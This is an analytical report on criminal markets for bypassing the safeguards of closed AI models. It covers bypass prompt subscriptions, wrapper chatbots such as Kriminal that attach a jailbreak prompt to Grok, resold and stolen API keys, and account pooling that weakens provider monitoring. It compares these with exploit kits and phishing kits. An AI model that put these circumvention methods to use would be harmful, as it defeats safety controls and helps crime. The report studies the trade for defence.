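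### How little of cybercrime was for sale

Van Wegberg and colleagues tested the wider claim that criminals can buy every part of an attack. They collected data from eight anonymous online markets, including Silk Road and AlphaBay, between 2011 and 2017. Most of the trade on these markets was in drugs. They listed the components that a criminal business might want to buy from others, used a program to sort listings into categories, and counted customer reviews to estimate sales.

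Components for use in further crime brought in about $8.5 million over the six years. About 93% of this came from "cash-out", a category that includes stolen card details and ways of turning stolen money into cash. Exploits brought in $17,603 from 115 listings. Most were ordinary, such as malicious Office documents, and the median asking price was about $5. The researchers found nothing on sale for three of the components on their list, including customer support for victims who have to pay a ransom.

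Sales were growing, but from such a low base that van Wegberg and colleagues call commoditization "a spottier phenomenon than was previously assumed". They point to ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The FBI estimated that it took in more than $1 billion in 2016. If newcomers could assemble a ransomware business from parts, such profits should have drawn many of them to the markets, and the trade in parts should have grown much faster than it did. At least one necessary part was still hard to buy, though the data don't show which.

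Buyers also cared who the seller was. Fewer than 10% of vendors took 80% of the revenue. A later study, *Go See a Specialist?* (van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020), reports that one listing could sell very well while an identical one did not. Delta, the newspaper of Delft University of Technology, adds that the leading vendors sold several kinds of product. If the listings were interchangeable, buyers should have cared less who sold them. They were probably paying partly for a reputation for honesty, as one would expect in a market with many cheats.

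The revenue figures are almost certainly too low, because not every customer leaves a review. For all of AlphaBay, including drugs, the same method gives $223 million, while a US court filing puts deposits at about $450 million (some of which may be double counting). Even if the $17,603 for exploits were doubled, the trade would still be very small.

A more serious limitation is that van Wegberg and colleagues studied anonymous markets, but expected the most valuable exploits to be sold in specialised or private ones. Allodi (2017) collected data first-hand from a prominent Russian cybercrime market because nobody had yet measured the economics of acquiring and deploying attacks. Van Wegberg and colleagues also acknowledge that anonymous markets are a poor place to sell subscriptions. Blackhole's author rented out the kit, and CAPTCHA solvers take prepaid orders through their own websites,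 so the two clearest examples of a commodity service would barely appear in the data. A count of bypasses listed on criminal markets could likewise miss a subscription service.

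## The market for bypassing closed models today

People do sell bypasses of closed models, mostly for between $13 and $300 a month. Many of the products advertised alongside them contain no bypass, though, and some buyers receive nothing at all. There are four kinds of offer:

| Offer | What the buyer should receive | Is it a bypass? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass prompts | Text to use with the buyer's own account on a closed model | Yes, while it works |
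| Wrappers | A chatbot under the seller's brand that passes questions to someone else's model | Only if that model is closed and would otherwise refuse |
| Resold access | Another person's account, or the API key that lets a program use it | Usually not |
| Hosted uncensored models | A chatbot that runs on an uncensored model | No |

### Bypass prompts, and how many people sell them

Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026), a white paper from a security company that monitors criminal forums, reports that a set of bypass instructions sells for about $30. Other sellers offer subscriptions. One, called BRUTUS, covers several well-known models, and Group-IB reports prices of $50 to $200 a month for services of this type.

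Subscribers are paying for updates, since the model's developer can patch any single prompt. Group-IB describes a template that went on sale in October and had reached defenders' public rule sets by December. The vendor released a second version a few weeks later. Group-IB reports no test of whether either version worked. Exploit kit authors kept their customers in much the same way, by releasing updates.

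People who sell bypass prompts also have to compete with free ones. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. It covered 13,353 listings on nine criminal markets and forums from late 2022 to October 2023, and found 14 paid services for writing malware, phishing emails or scam websites. It also found 198 free chatbots for the same purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people share chatbots they have set up. Of the 182 different bypass prompts the study recovered, 179 came from the free chatbots. On FlowGPT, people had used each malicious chatbot about 10,600 times on average.

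Nobody has a reliable count of the offers. Group-IB reports on its web page about detecting bypasses that its analysts had tracked 251 requests and offers by the end of September 2025, almost twice as many as in all of 2024. But the quarterly chart in the white paper behind that page adds up to 106 posts for the first nine months of 2025 and 108 for all of 2024. At that pace, 2025 would have ended about 30% above 2024. The white paper gives 251 as the number of posts about OpenAI's models since January 2021, possibly including duplicates.

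Other companies' totals are far larger. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, examined more than 7,400 posts about AI on criminal forums. Over 77% of them, about 5,700, discussed getting around the restrictions on public models. BI.ZONE seems to have counted any discussion of the subject, while Group-IB counted posts that contained or sold bypass prompts.

These counts indicate interest but little else. Sellers repeat their advertisements, and private deals leave no posts to count. The companies that publish the counts also sell protection against the activity they track, so they may benefit from high numbers.

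Offers for the newest models are harder to find. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) found people on the messaging app Telegram offering bypasses for Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, including one who claimed to have them for nearly every major model. It found no Telegram offers for Claude Fable 5, which fits FAR.AI's failure to find a universal bypass for that model a month later. But sellers had had little time to produce one. According to ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and took it offline three days later, when the US government restricted foreign access after discovering a bypass. The model did not return until July.

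### Wrappers

ThreatDown, another security company, concludes that most of what people sell as criminal AI is a wrapper, a resold account or a fraud, and that models built by criminals are extremely rare. Evidence from 2023 was consistent with this. Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 paid services. Two were just bypass prompts. The researchers identified the models behind the other seven from source code, hosting pages and network traffic, and in three cases by training a program to recognise each model's style of answer. Six ran on OpenAI's models, and one, FreedomGPT, ran on an uncensored open-weight model.

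Three of the six used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. The other three used Davinci models, an older OpenAI family that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored because it answered harmful requests without filtering, so there was little to bypass. Most of the free chatbots were also built on closed models, and only two of the 198 used an uncensored open-weight model.

The original WormGPT, the best-known name in the trade, also reportedly ran on an open-weight base model rather than bypassing a closed model's safeguards. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, totaling $28,325, made to its cryptocurrency addresses over eight weeks in 2023. The researchers paid for access but never received it, so the revenue is poor evidence that customers got a working product. The creator shut the service down that year after a journalist identified him.

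Other sellers then took over the WormGPT name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two successors examined by the security firm Cato Networks. One passed its customers' questions to Grok with a bypass prompt attached. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model, so its seller could have run it without a closed provider. Such imitations typically cost €60 to €100 a month. A buyer of "WormGPT" may therefore get a bypassed closed model, an altered open-weight model, or nothing.

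Xanthorox is a clearer case of a seller hiding a closed model. Its operator advertised a custom, private AI running on the operator's own machines. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that Xanthorox ran on several outside products, including Google's Gemini, and that Google had disabled the accounts involved. Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, written for the security company Trend Micro, had reached a similar conclusion and gives the price as $300 a month. Group-IB's white paper still lists the product (as "Xantrox") among self-hosted chatbots. Google's report is more reliable because Google could check its own customer accounts.

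Xanthorox's website was still online in June 2026, four months after the ban, when ThreatDown mapped it along with the sites of three other sellers. ThreatDown found commercial suppliers behind all four.

ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examines another of these services, Kriminal. It has a free plan and paid plans that range from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Its operators told forum readers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". However, its website's public code listed AI suppliers, with Grok as the main engine for every chat. When ThreatDown questioned the chatbot, it also identified itself as Grok and disclosed a bypass prompt that is sent with each request.

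The code and the chatbot's own answer both point to Grok, but the code lists models from the Grok 3 family, while the chatbot called itself Grok 4. The code is stronger evidence because chatbots are often wrong about their own version and an operator can make one give any name. The code also lists Claude for long documents, at 15 cents a message instead of 10. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that nothing else confirms this, and the code doesn't show how the operators got access to Claude. ThreatDown established which model answers Kriminal's customers but published no figures on how often it answers harmful requests.

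Kriminal may have very little business. Its home page claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. At ten cents each, 18,400 messages would bring in $1,840. According to SiliconANGLE, neither xAI nor Anthropic had said by late August whether it had acted against the accounts involved.

### Stolen, pooled and resold accounts

A stolen account gives the buyer access to a closed model and changes the cost of trying to bypass its safeguards, but the model still refuses the same requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that criminals take API keys from poorly secured open-source AI tools and sell them on a thriving black market, leaving the owners to pay for the buyers' use. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) shows stolen AI accounts on sale in criminal forums and describes this part of the market as overlooked.

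ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found a seller who offered API keys for several models at 80% below the official price. With such a key, a bypass attempt that normally costs 15 cents in fees would cost three cents. Being banned also matters less to somebody who has paid little for the account.

OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted security teams access with fewer restrictions so that they can test their clients' defences. The same seller advertised these more valuable accounts for $140, then raised the price in steps to $600, citing high demand. Another forum member claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest could not verify that the accounts were real.

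If the accounts on sale were vetted, selling them would be a bypass, because vetting is a safeguard and buyers would get help it is meant to deny them. Buyers don't need to find a prompt that gets past the model's refusals, and patching those refusals would not affect the trade. The account is the main expense. A $600 account would have to last for 300 tasks to bring its cost down to $2 per task, so banning accounts quickly would work well against this trade.

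Some attackers obtain accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes free software that automatically signs up for premium AI accounts, getting past the CAPTCHA and phone check. It also describes tools that pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection. Pooling spreads one user's requests over many accounts, which weakens the provider's monitoring. The cases Google names involve hacking groups linked to China that wanted access for themselves. Google warns that people could use the pooling tools to resell access, but doesn't describe a shop that does so.

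In December 2024, Microsoft sued one group of resellers, which it calls Storm-2139, in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges that members collected customers' exposed login details, used them to access the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service, and bypassed the safeguards. It says they then resold the access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

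Microsoft describes a division of labour in Storm-2139 that resembles the exploit kit trade. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them at different levels of service and price, and customers used them to make images. Storm-2139 is the best-documented case of stolen access and a working bypass being sold as a single product. Its customers used a closed image generator even though altered open-weight ones were free.

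### Hosted uncensored models

Some sellers do run uncensored models. Group-IB tried Nytheon AI, a subscription chatbot sold through Telegram, and confirmed that it answered without ethical restrictions. Its sellers say it blends DeepSeek-V3, Mistral and Llama models and runs entirely on their own servers. Group-IB puts the price of such services at $30 to $200 a month and estimates that at least three vendors have more than 1,000 customers between them. That estimate may be too high, since Group-IB also counts Xanthorox as self-hosted.

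Buyers pay to use a large computer and to avoid installing anything, much as they do at a legal company like Venice.ai, and no closed model is involved.

### Why sellers of "uncensored" AI rent closed models

Xanthorox, Kriminal and one of the WormGPT imitations were all advertised as uncensored AI but turned out to rely on closed models. Their operators chose to pay Google or xAI and risk being cut off, even though thousands of uncensored models were available free. This fits poorly with the argument that uncensored models are a source of cheap bypasses for closed safeguards.

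One explanation is that customers want better answers than a free model gives. Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote in January 2026 that no uncensored model people could run locally was as powerful as the version of Gemini behind Xanthorox. Open-weight models have improved since then, but the best are too large to run on a home computer. Kriminal's choice of suppliers also supports this explanation. Its operators already had access to Llama and Mistral models through an intermediary, but they used Grok for the main work and the other models only for specialised jobs.

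The other explanation is that free uncensored models have taken most of the customers, and only access to closed models is still worth paying for. ThreatDown thinks a criminal would easily choose a free model that runs offline and leaves no records with a provider over GhostGPT, a chatbot that costs $50 a week. ReliaQuest sees forum members moving towards uncensored models such as Qwen and Dolphin, which are less capable but predictable and private. It says closed models still attract people who want higher-quality output.

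The second explanation, that free models left nothing else to sell, can't be the whole story, because people pay for Nytheon AI. The first has a weakness too, since a seller whose customers wanted Gemini would probably advertise it, but the operators of Xanthorox and Kriminal hid their suppliers. They surely did this partly to avoid being banned. They also seem to believe that customers want independence from the big AI companies, and they fake it because renting a closed model is easier than running a good uncensored one. The resold security accounts are better evidence of a demand for quality, because buyers knew they were getting GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 and some were apparently willing to pay hundreds of dollars.

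The two explanations probably apply to different customers. People with simple tasks use free models, and the smaller number with harder tasks pay to bypass a closed model's safeguards. If so, the trade in bypasses should shrink as open-weight models catch up and recover whenever a much better closed model comes out. BI.ZONE did see a burst of discussion about bypassing restrictions in December 2025 and January 2026, which it attributes to the November releases of Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. However, this is only one episode, and an increase in discussion doesn't show that sales rose.

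None of these investigations found direct evidence of sellers using uncensored models to produce bypasses. They might well have missed it, because they examined advertisements and finished products, and a prompt doesn't show who or what wrote it. The uncensored models found in the market answer customers' questions themselves, so they compete with sellers of bypasses.

### The five tests

**Standard product: no.** Two Kriminal subscribers on the same plan get the same service, but a rival's service may be much better or worse. Lin and colleagues gave the same requests to all nine of the services they obtained. The table shows how often the answer to a request for malware contained code that would compile, meaning that a computer accepted it as a valid program:

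| Service | Price in 2023 | Underlying model | Code that compiled | Working in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | No |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | No |
| Evil-GPT | $10 once | Davinci-003 | 57% | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | Davinci-002 | 52% | No |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Bypass prompts only | 29% | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | No |
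| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Llama 2, uncensored | 21% | Yes |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Bypass prompts only | 11% | Yes |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | Yes |

EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all used GPT-3.5, yet their results ranged from 67% to 5%. Price did not predict quality. These products are old, and nobody has published a comparable test of current ones. Rapid7's description of the 2026 market gives little reason to expect more uniformity. Rapid7 regards most of the brand names as disposable and finds that some services are useful while others are public models resold at inflated prices.

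Sellers publish their prices, which are low. Even Xanthorox costs less than the $399 one malware author asked for a ready-made worm in 2023. Rapid7 warns that prices change quickly because of takedowns, fraud and rebranding, but even much higher prices would do little to deter an extortionist.

Wrappers require no skill to use. The customer types a question into a chat window and doesn't have to know that a bypass is involved. Buyers of prompts need a little more skill, because they have to keep an account open and notice when the prompt stops working. A stolen API key is of little use to someone who can't connect software to it.

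**The market does not offer lasting, checkable quality.** Only four of the nine services still worked in March 2024, and the four that had produced the best code were all gone. Three of those stopped because OpenAI retired the Davinci models in January. Yet 24 of the 25 advertisements that Lin and colleagues collected were still up, so a count of advertisements in 2024 would have greatly overstated what people could buy. A few current sellers have lasted longer. Ciancaglini and Sancho see the market settling around a handful of established names, and Xanthorox outlived Google's ban.

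Customers also have trouble judging what they are buying, and sellers of AI, unlike CAPTCHA solvers, charge whether or not the answer is any good. Three of the ten services that Lin and colleagues paid for never arrived. When the researchers asked for programs to attack two known flaws in a call-centre system, they got 50, of which 22 compiled and none succeeded. The phishing emails were more usable, but volunteers recognised 78% of them as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from other sources.

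**Sellers can easily expand supply only for weakly protected models.** A seller can copy a prompt for nothing and rent as much of a closed model as customers will pay for. But a ban can cut off all of a wrapper's customers at once, and the seller needs a new bypass after each patch. Revenue from sixteen of Kriminal's cheapest subscriptions would cover what FAR.AI estimates it costs to find a first universal bypass of Grok 4.5 in any field except biology. The best-documented wrappers run on Grok and Gemini, the two models that FAR.AI bypassed. A seller offering Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would still need experts, a security team's account, or an automated attacker better than any that researchers have shown to work on those models.

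## Whether packaged tools lower skill and raise volume and harm

The argument's last premise is that packaging lowers the skill an attacker needs and raises the volume of harm. Whether this is true depends on who buys bypasses and what they do with them, so even a thriving market wouldn't prove it. The premise combines four quantities: the skill an attack takes, the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the total harm.

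Suppose 100 experts each make ten attacks a month, and each attack costs its victim $1,000 on average. Then someone starts selling a package that requires no expertise. In one scenario, 400 novices buy it and each make 20 attacks a month, but they choose poor targets and cause an average loss of only $10 per attack. In the other, only the experts buy it, and they use the time it saves to make twice as many attacks.

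| | Before | Novices buy the package | Only experts buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Attacks per month | 1,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Losses per month | $1,000,000 | $1,080,000 | $2,000,000 |

In these invented figures, there are nine times as many attacks with the novices but losses rise by only 8%, while with the experts losses double with no new attackers. The same problem affects real evidence, which usually covers one or two of the four quantities.

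### Attacks after a flaw becomes public

A zero-day attack uses a software flaw that nobody has disclosed publicly. While the flaw is secret, only the people who found or bought it can use it, and a buyer may pay up to $500,000. After disclosure, anyone can read about it for free. Comparing the periods before and after disclosure gives some idea of what happens when a scarce technique becomes free.

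Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, made this comparison with data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software between 2008 and 2011. They looked up which malicious files exploited each publicly known flaw, then searched records of past downloads to see when those files first appeared. They counted a file as a zero-day attack if someone had downloaded it before the flaw was disclosed.

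They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used in secret for an average of 312 days. Fifteen of the 18 had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Some of the new files were probably old attacks that criminals had repackaged to avoid detection, but the researchers doubt that this explains an increase of that size. They think other criminals were copying attacks that had already worked.

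The largest increase isn't typical, and it started from a very small base. The 18 flaws may not be typical either, because the method missed about eight a year that Symantec's analysts had found by other means. The study is still good evidence that free knowledge can greatly increase the number of attacks. It doesn't show how many attackers there were, how skilled they were or what the victims lost. A published bypass of a closed model would probably spread less, since the developer can patch it for everyone.

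### Free source code: the Mirai botnet

The release of Mirai's source code is more like the free download of an uncensored model. Mirai was malware that took over cameras, home routers and similar devices by trying common default passwords, forming a network called a botnet. The person controlling the botnet could order all the devices to flood a website with traffic until it stopped responding. On September 30, 2016, Mirai's author published the code on a hacking forum, and anyone could then build a botnet with it.

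Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, tracked the Mirai malware from August 2016 to February 2017. They monitored 4.7 million internet addresses for connection attempts from infected devices trying to find others to infect, and collected 1,028 samples of the malware. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the commands it received.

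The researchers identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, which suggests that several people were running their own versions. Three weeks after the release, the busiest group attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. Samples from this group showed no sign of improvement over time. Another group kept adding features but ranked only 19th of the 33 by traffic. Running a large botnet therefore took little original programming, though an operator still had to set up servers and keep them online.

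The number of new attackers is less clear. Several groups of servers attacked the same victims, so one person may have run more than one group.

Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September, mostly before its author released the code. It reached 600,000 in late November, after someone added a new way to break into home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers, and other network companies had probably acted too. The various people running Mirai botnets then had fewer devices in total than the original botnet had before the release.

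SecurityWeek reports a higher early count from the network company Level3 Communications. By watching control servers, Level3 found that the number of infected devices more than doubled after the release, to nearly 500,000. Antonakakis and colleagues counted only devices that were searching for victims at the start of each hour, because a device can appear twice in a running total if its address changes. Even if Level3's count is right, the increase didn't last.

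Akamai's recordings showed 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, but they began only three days before the release, so there is no useful earlier rate for comparison. Some of the attacks hurt only other criminals. Mirai deleted rival malware from the devices it infected, and its operators attacked each other's control servers. When the researchers grouped these servers by the orders they sent, 26 of the 93 groups had been attacked at least once.

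Mirai's release almost certainly lowered the skill needed for attacks and probably increased the number of operators, but it is unclear how much extra harm it caused. Nine days before the release, the original botnet made one of the largest attacks on record, on the website of Krebs on Security. The attack on Dyn came after the release and affected far more people. Antonakakis and colleagues didn't estimate the cost of either attack.

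### Phishing kits that defeat two-factor login

Two-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough. Criminals can rent phishing kits that get around it. The kit shows the victim a copy of a login page, passes the password and code to the real site, and keeps the session cookie, a small piece of data that proves the user has logged in. These kits are the closest match to a bypass sold by subscription, because the customer pays to get past a safeguard that someone else runs.

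One of the largest was Tycoon2FA, which appeared in August 2023. According to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026), prices started at $120 for ten days or $350 for a month. The control panel gave customers ready-made pages and emails, hosting, and a list of the accounts they had captured. Many of the web addresses lasted only one to three days, so customers were paying for replacements, as people who rented exploit kits did. Buyers also had a choice of sellers. Sekoia counted eleven major kits of this kind in early 2025, according to teiss' *Adversary-in-the-middle phishing attacks surge globally in 2025*, an article the security company sponsored.

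By mid-2025, Tycoon2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) links the service to an estimated 96,000 victims since 2023, fewer than one for every 300 emails blocked in that month alone. Trend Micro's *Europol, Microsoft, TrendAI™ and Collaborators Halt Tycoon 2FA Operations* reports that the service had about 2,000 users. That averages 48 victims per user, though a few heavy users may account for most of them.

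Customers of the Tycoon2FA kit didn't need to know how to intercept a login, which is a difficult skill. They still had to send the phishing emails themselves and find a way to profit from the stolen accounts. Microsoft concludes that the kit let less skilled criminals defeat two-factor login, but it infers this from the kit's design and has published no data on the customers' abilities.

It is also unclear whether the kits created new phishers. Intel 471's *Born to Bypass MFA* explains that ordinary phishing kits stopped working as two-factor login spread, and that criminals developed Tycoon2FA's interception feature in response. Many customers may have been replacing a tool that no longer worked. Microsoft thinks others came from two rival services, Caffeine and RaccoonO365, after those were disrupted. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) describes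 how Tycoon2FA's users moved on to other attacks after police and companies disrupted it. This is consistent with a fairly stable group of criminals changing tools.

But the kits could have raised harm without adding any phishers. If nobody had sold a way around two-factor login, many of these customers would have had to give up or learn a new skill. A packaged bypass for closed AI models can likewise do damage by letting existing criminals carry on, even if the number of attacks never rises above its old level.

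### What limits growth

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den* (2021), treat cybercriminals as entrepreneurs and ask what allows a new kind of crime to start, what keeps people out, how it grows and what eventually stops it. A packaged bypass lowers a barrier to entry but may not remove the main obstacle to growth.

Cashing out is often such an obstacle. Suppose a gang can break into ten bank accounts a week but only has enough people to move money out of five. A tool that lets it break into 100 accounts won't increase its income until it finds more people to move the money. In the anonymous markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied, cash-out products made up most of the trade in components for further crime, which is consistent with cashing out being an obstacle.

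Criminals also have trouble paying for growth. According to a co-author's summary of the paper on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, a malware gang can't raise money from investors and has to expand out of its profits, with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A bypass seller who has to spend $4,000 on an expert's time after every patch would need to have earned that money already.

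Criminal businesses also need people to keep servers running and answer customers' questions. *Crime is boring* describes how they hand this tedious work to poorly paid contractors, who burn out, and services sometimes close as a result. AI could ease this shortage of workers without anyone bypassing its safeguards, because maintaining a server is ordinary work that there is no reason to block.

Competition also limits growth, because new entrants often want the same victims or infected machines, as Mirai's operators did. The number of attacks can then rise while the average attacker earns less.

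### What forum users get from AI

The most extensive evidence about AI comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*. They searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "Claude", "GPT" and "prompt", and kept discussions that began between November 2022 and December 10, 2025, which left 97,895 threads. Many of these had little to do with AI, because the search terms included common words such as "model".

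The researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics a computer program identified. They used a language model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about using AI to write code. These were longer and more detailed, but would have been misleading on their own because other uses of AI were much more common in the first 600. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

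Until late 2024, developers regularly advertised "dark AI", meaning chatbots that supposedly had no restrictions. Most discussion of them consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from these chatbots or used them to build working tools. The self-described developers of one product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and anybody could do as well with a well-known bypass. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, whose smaller study of 160 threads Hughes and colleagues cite, also found very little successful use of dark AI.

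One reason is that beginners already had packaged tools. Scripts and attack programs circulate on the forums, often free, and a beginner can run one without understanding it. Code from a chatbot is less useful to someone who can't tell why it fails. Experienced programmers saved time, but mostly on ordinary programming, which didn't require a bypass. Many newcomers also wanted to learn from other people and belong to a community, which a chatbot couldn't offer.

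Forum members had early success bypassing mainstream models. After late 2024, they complained that bypasses were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week, although they found DeepSeek easier to bypass. They turned to models that run offline, which no developer can patch, but these were slower, needed powerful hardware and gave much worse answers.

Such short lifespans make a bypass expensive for someone working alone. A bypass that lasts five days covers 50 tasks for a criminal who does ten a day. That works out to $5.56 per task if the bypass cost $278 to find, and $80 if it cost $4,000. The complaints seem to conflict with 0DIN's finding that more than a third of previously validated attacks still worked on GPT-5.4, but bypasses that people share openly may fail sooner because developers can find them too.

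Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to hold back large-scale misuse, even when they are fairly easy to get around. They don't claim that safeguards stop a determined attacker. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests mainly on complaints and the absence of success stories, and the study has no comparison group of criminals who faced no safeguards.

Fake sexual images come closest to that comparison. In 2023, a forum seller was charging $1 for a fake nude image of a real woman, or $75 for 90. Customers apparently paid because they couldn't easily make the images themselves. In early 2026, Grok's image generator let people make such images with very few restrictions, and the resulting abuse led to calls to ban the platform. This supports the premise that an easy tool raises harm, although Hughes and colleagues don't give a count of the images, and Grok's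 users didn't need to buy a bypass. The researchers suggest tracking the prices of image services, since a falling price could signal weaker safeguards.

A later update extended the data to July 10, 2026, and added another 575 threads. From January, forum members used Claude for coding on a large scale, as ordinary programmers did. Most used it for routine parts of their projects, and newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful without expertise. Bypasses had become more elaborate, and scammers had started selling fake access to Claude.

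Many forum members announced that they had finished a project with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Others reported falling prices for software work. AI had made software easier to produce, but the difficulty of producing it hadn't been limiting their income.

AI had made the most difference to schemes that already relied on automation and earned very little per attempt, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, growth was limited. Some romance fraudsters said that people had become more suspicious of automated messages or were turning to chatbots for companionship. Much of this activity doesn't require bypassing safeguards. A request for a blog post is unlikely to trigger a refusal, even if the customer plans to put the post on a spam website.

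### Attackers who don't post on forums

The study covers only forums that are open to anyone, so Hughes and colleagues couldn't observe invitation-only groups or criminals who talk only in private. They acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord. People making money from AI also have a reason to keep quiet about it.

The researchers reply that if AI had given criminals a major advantage, guides and tools based on it would have appeared for sale on the forums. This is a good argument about techniques that beginners could use, because selling to beginners is profitable. The argument is weaker for techniques used by skilled groups, which may earn more by keeping a technique to themselves.

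In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a case of this kind. Well-known criminals working together had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second step of two-factor login. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google told the tool's developer about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

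Google is highly confident that the criminals used AI to find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. It hasn't said which model the criminals used or whether they had to bypass any safeguards, so it could have been an uncensored model.

In forum threads up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new flaw. Either the technique spread in 2026 or skilled criminals were already using it undetected. The people in Google's case were not novices, so the case is evidence that AI can help experts do more. As in the example with the 100 experts, that could greatly increase harm without lowering the skill needed to start.

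Uren's hacker, who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models, is harder to reconcile with the forum evidence because he was not an expert. His case shows that closed models can help a less skilled person carry out serious attacks, though one case can't show how many others like him there are. But there is no sign that he paid anyone for a bypass.

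## Why exploit kits declined and which defences carry over

A market in packaged attacks can collapse within months. Exploit kit traffic hit a record in January 2016 and was 93% lower by the end of the year, according to Proofpoint's *Quarterly Threat Summary*, a security company's review of attacks on its customers. Criminals also stopped developing new kits. SecurityWeek reports that Recorded Future, a company that monitors criminal forums, counted 26 new kits in 2016 and 10 in 2017. The total fell to five in 2018, according to Recorded Future's *Microsoft Targeted by 8 of 10 Top Vulnerabilities in 2018*, and Recorded Future found four in 2019. (Dark Reading's *Microsoft Office Dominates Most Exploited List* puts the 2016 figure at 62, probably by mistaking the 62% fall from 26 to 10 for a number of kits.)

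Whether AI developers could do the same to the trade in bypasses depends on what caused the fall.

### Arrests and the price of Neutrino

An earlier arrest had not ended the trade in exploit kits. After Russian authorities arrested Blackhole's author in 2013, rival kits competed to replace it, and Angler won. Biasini, a researcher at Cisco's Talos group, considers Angler more sophisticated than Blackhole ever was. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, also dates Angler's rise to after the arrest.

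Angler infected about 100,000 computers a month in early 2016, according to a Microsoft review that Vulners republished. In June, Russian police announced the arrest of a gang accused of stealing about $45 million with malware called Lurk, and Angler vanished within a week. Loeb (2016) cautioned that the timing proved nothing. Kaspersky, which had assisted in the arrests and knew the evidence well, later concluded from the gang's computer systems that the gang had written Angler and rented it out (*Angler by Lurk*, 2016).

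After Angler disappeared, the operators of Neutrino, one of the remaining kits, raised its rent from $3,500 to $7,000 a month and stopped renting it by the week. SC Media's *Neutrino rental price doubles as Nuclear and Angler disappear* reports the same new price from another security company, Check Point, and says this was close to the usual rent for Nuclear, a kit that had closed in April.

The increase suggests that criminals still wanted exploit kits in June 2016. If customers had already been leaving for other methods, Neutrino's operators would have had little reason to charge more. But $7,000 was an asking price, which doesn't show how many people paid it.

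The effect on a renter depends on how much they earn from each infected computer. Suppose 100,000 visitors cost $300 and the kit breaks into 9% of their computers, as in the earlier Blackhole example. Each of the 9,000 infected computers costs about 42 cents at the old Neutrino price and about 81 cents at the new one. A spammer who earns 50 cents a year from each computer, Herley and Florêncio's estimate, would go from a small profit to a loss.

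The new rent would hardly affect a ransomware gang. Biasini estimates that Angler's users made about $60 million a year from ransomware, which works out to $50 per computer if they infected the 100,000 computers a month that Microsoft counted. The true figure is probably lower, since Microsoft can't see every infection, but even $5 per computer would easily cover the new rent. Removing a supplier therefore did most to deter the criminals who earned least per victim, much as the price of solving CAPTCHAs does.

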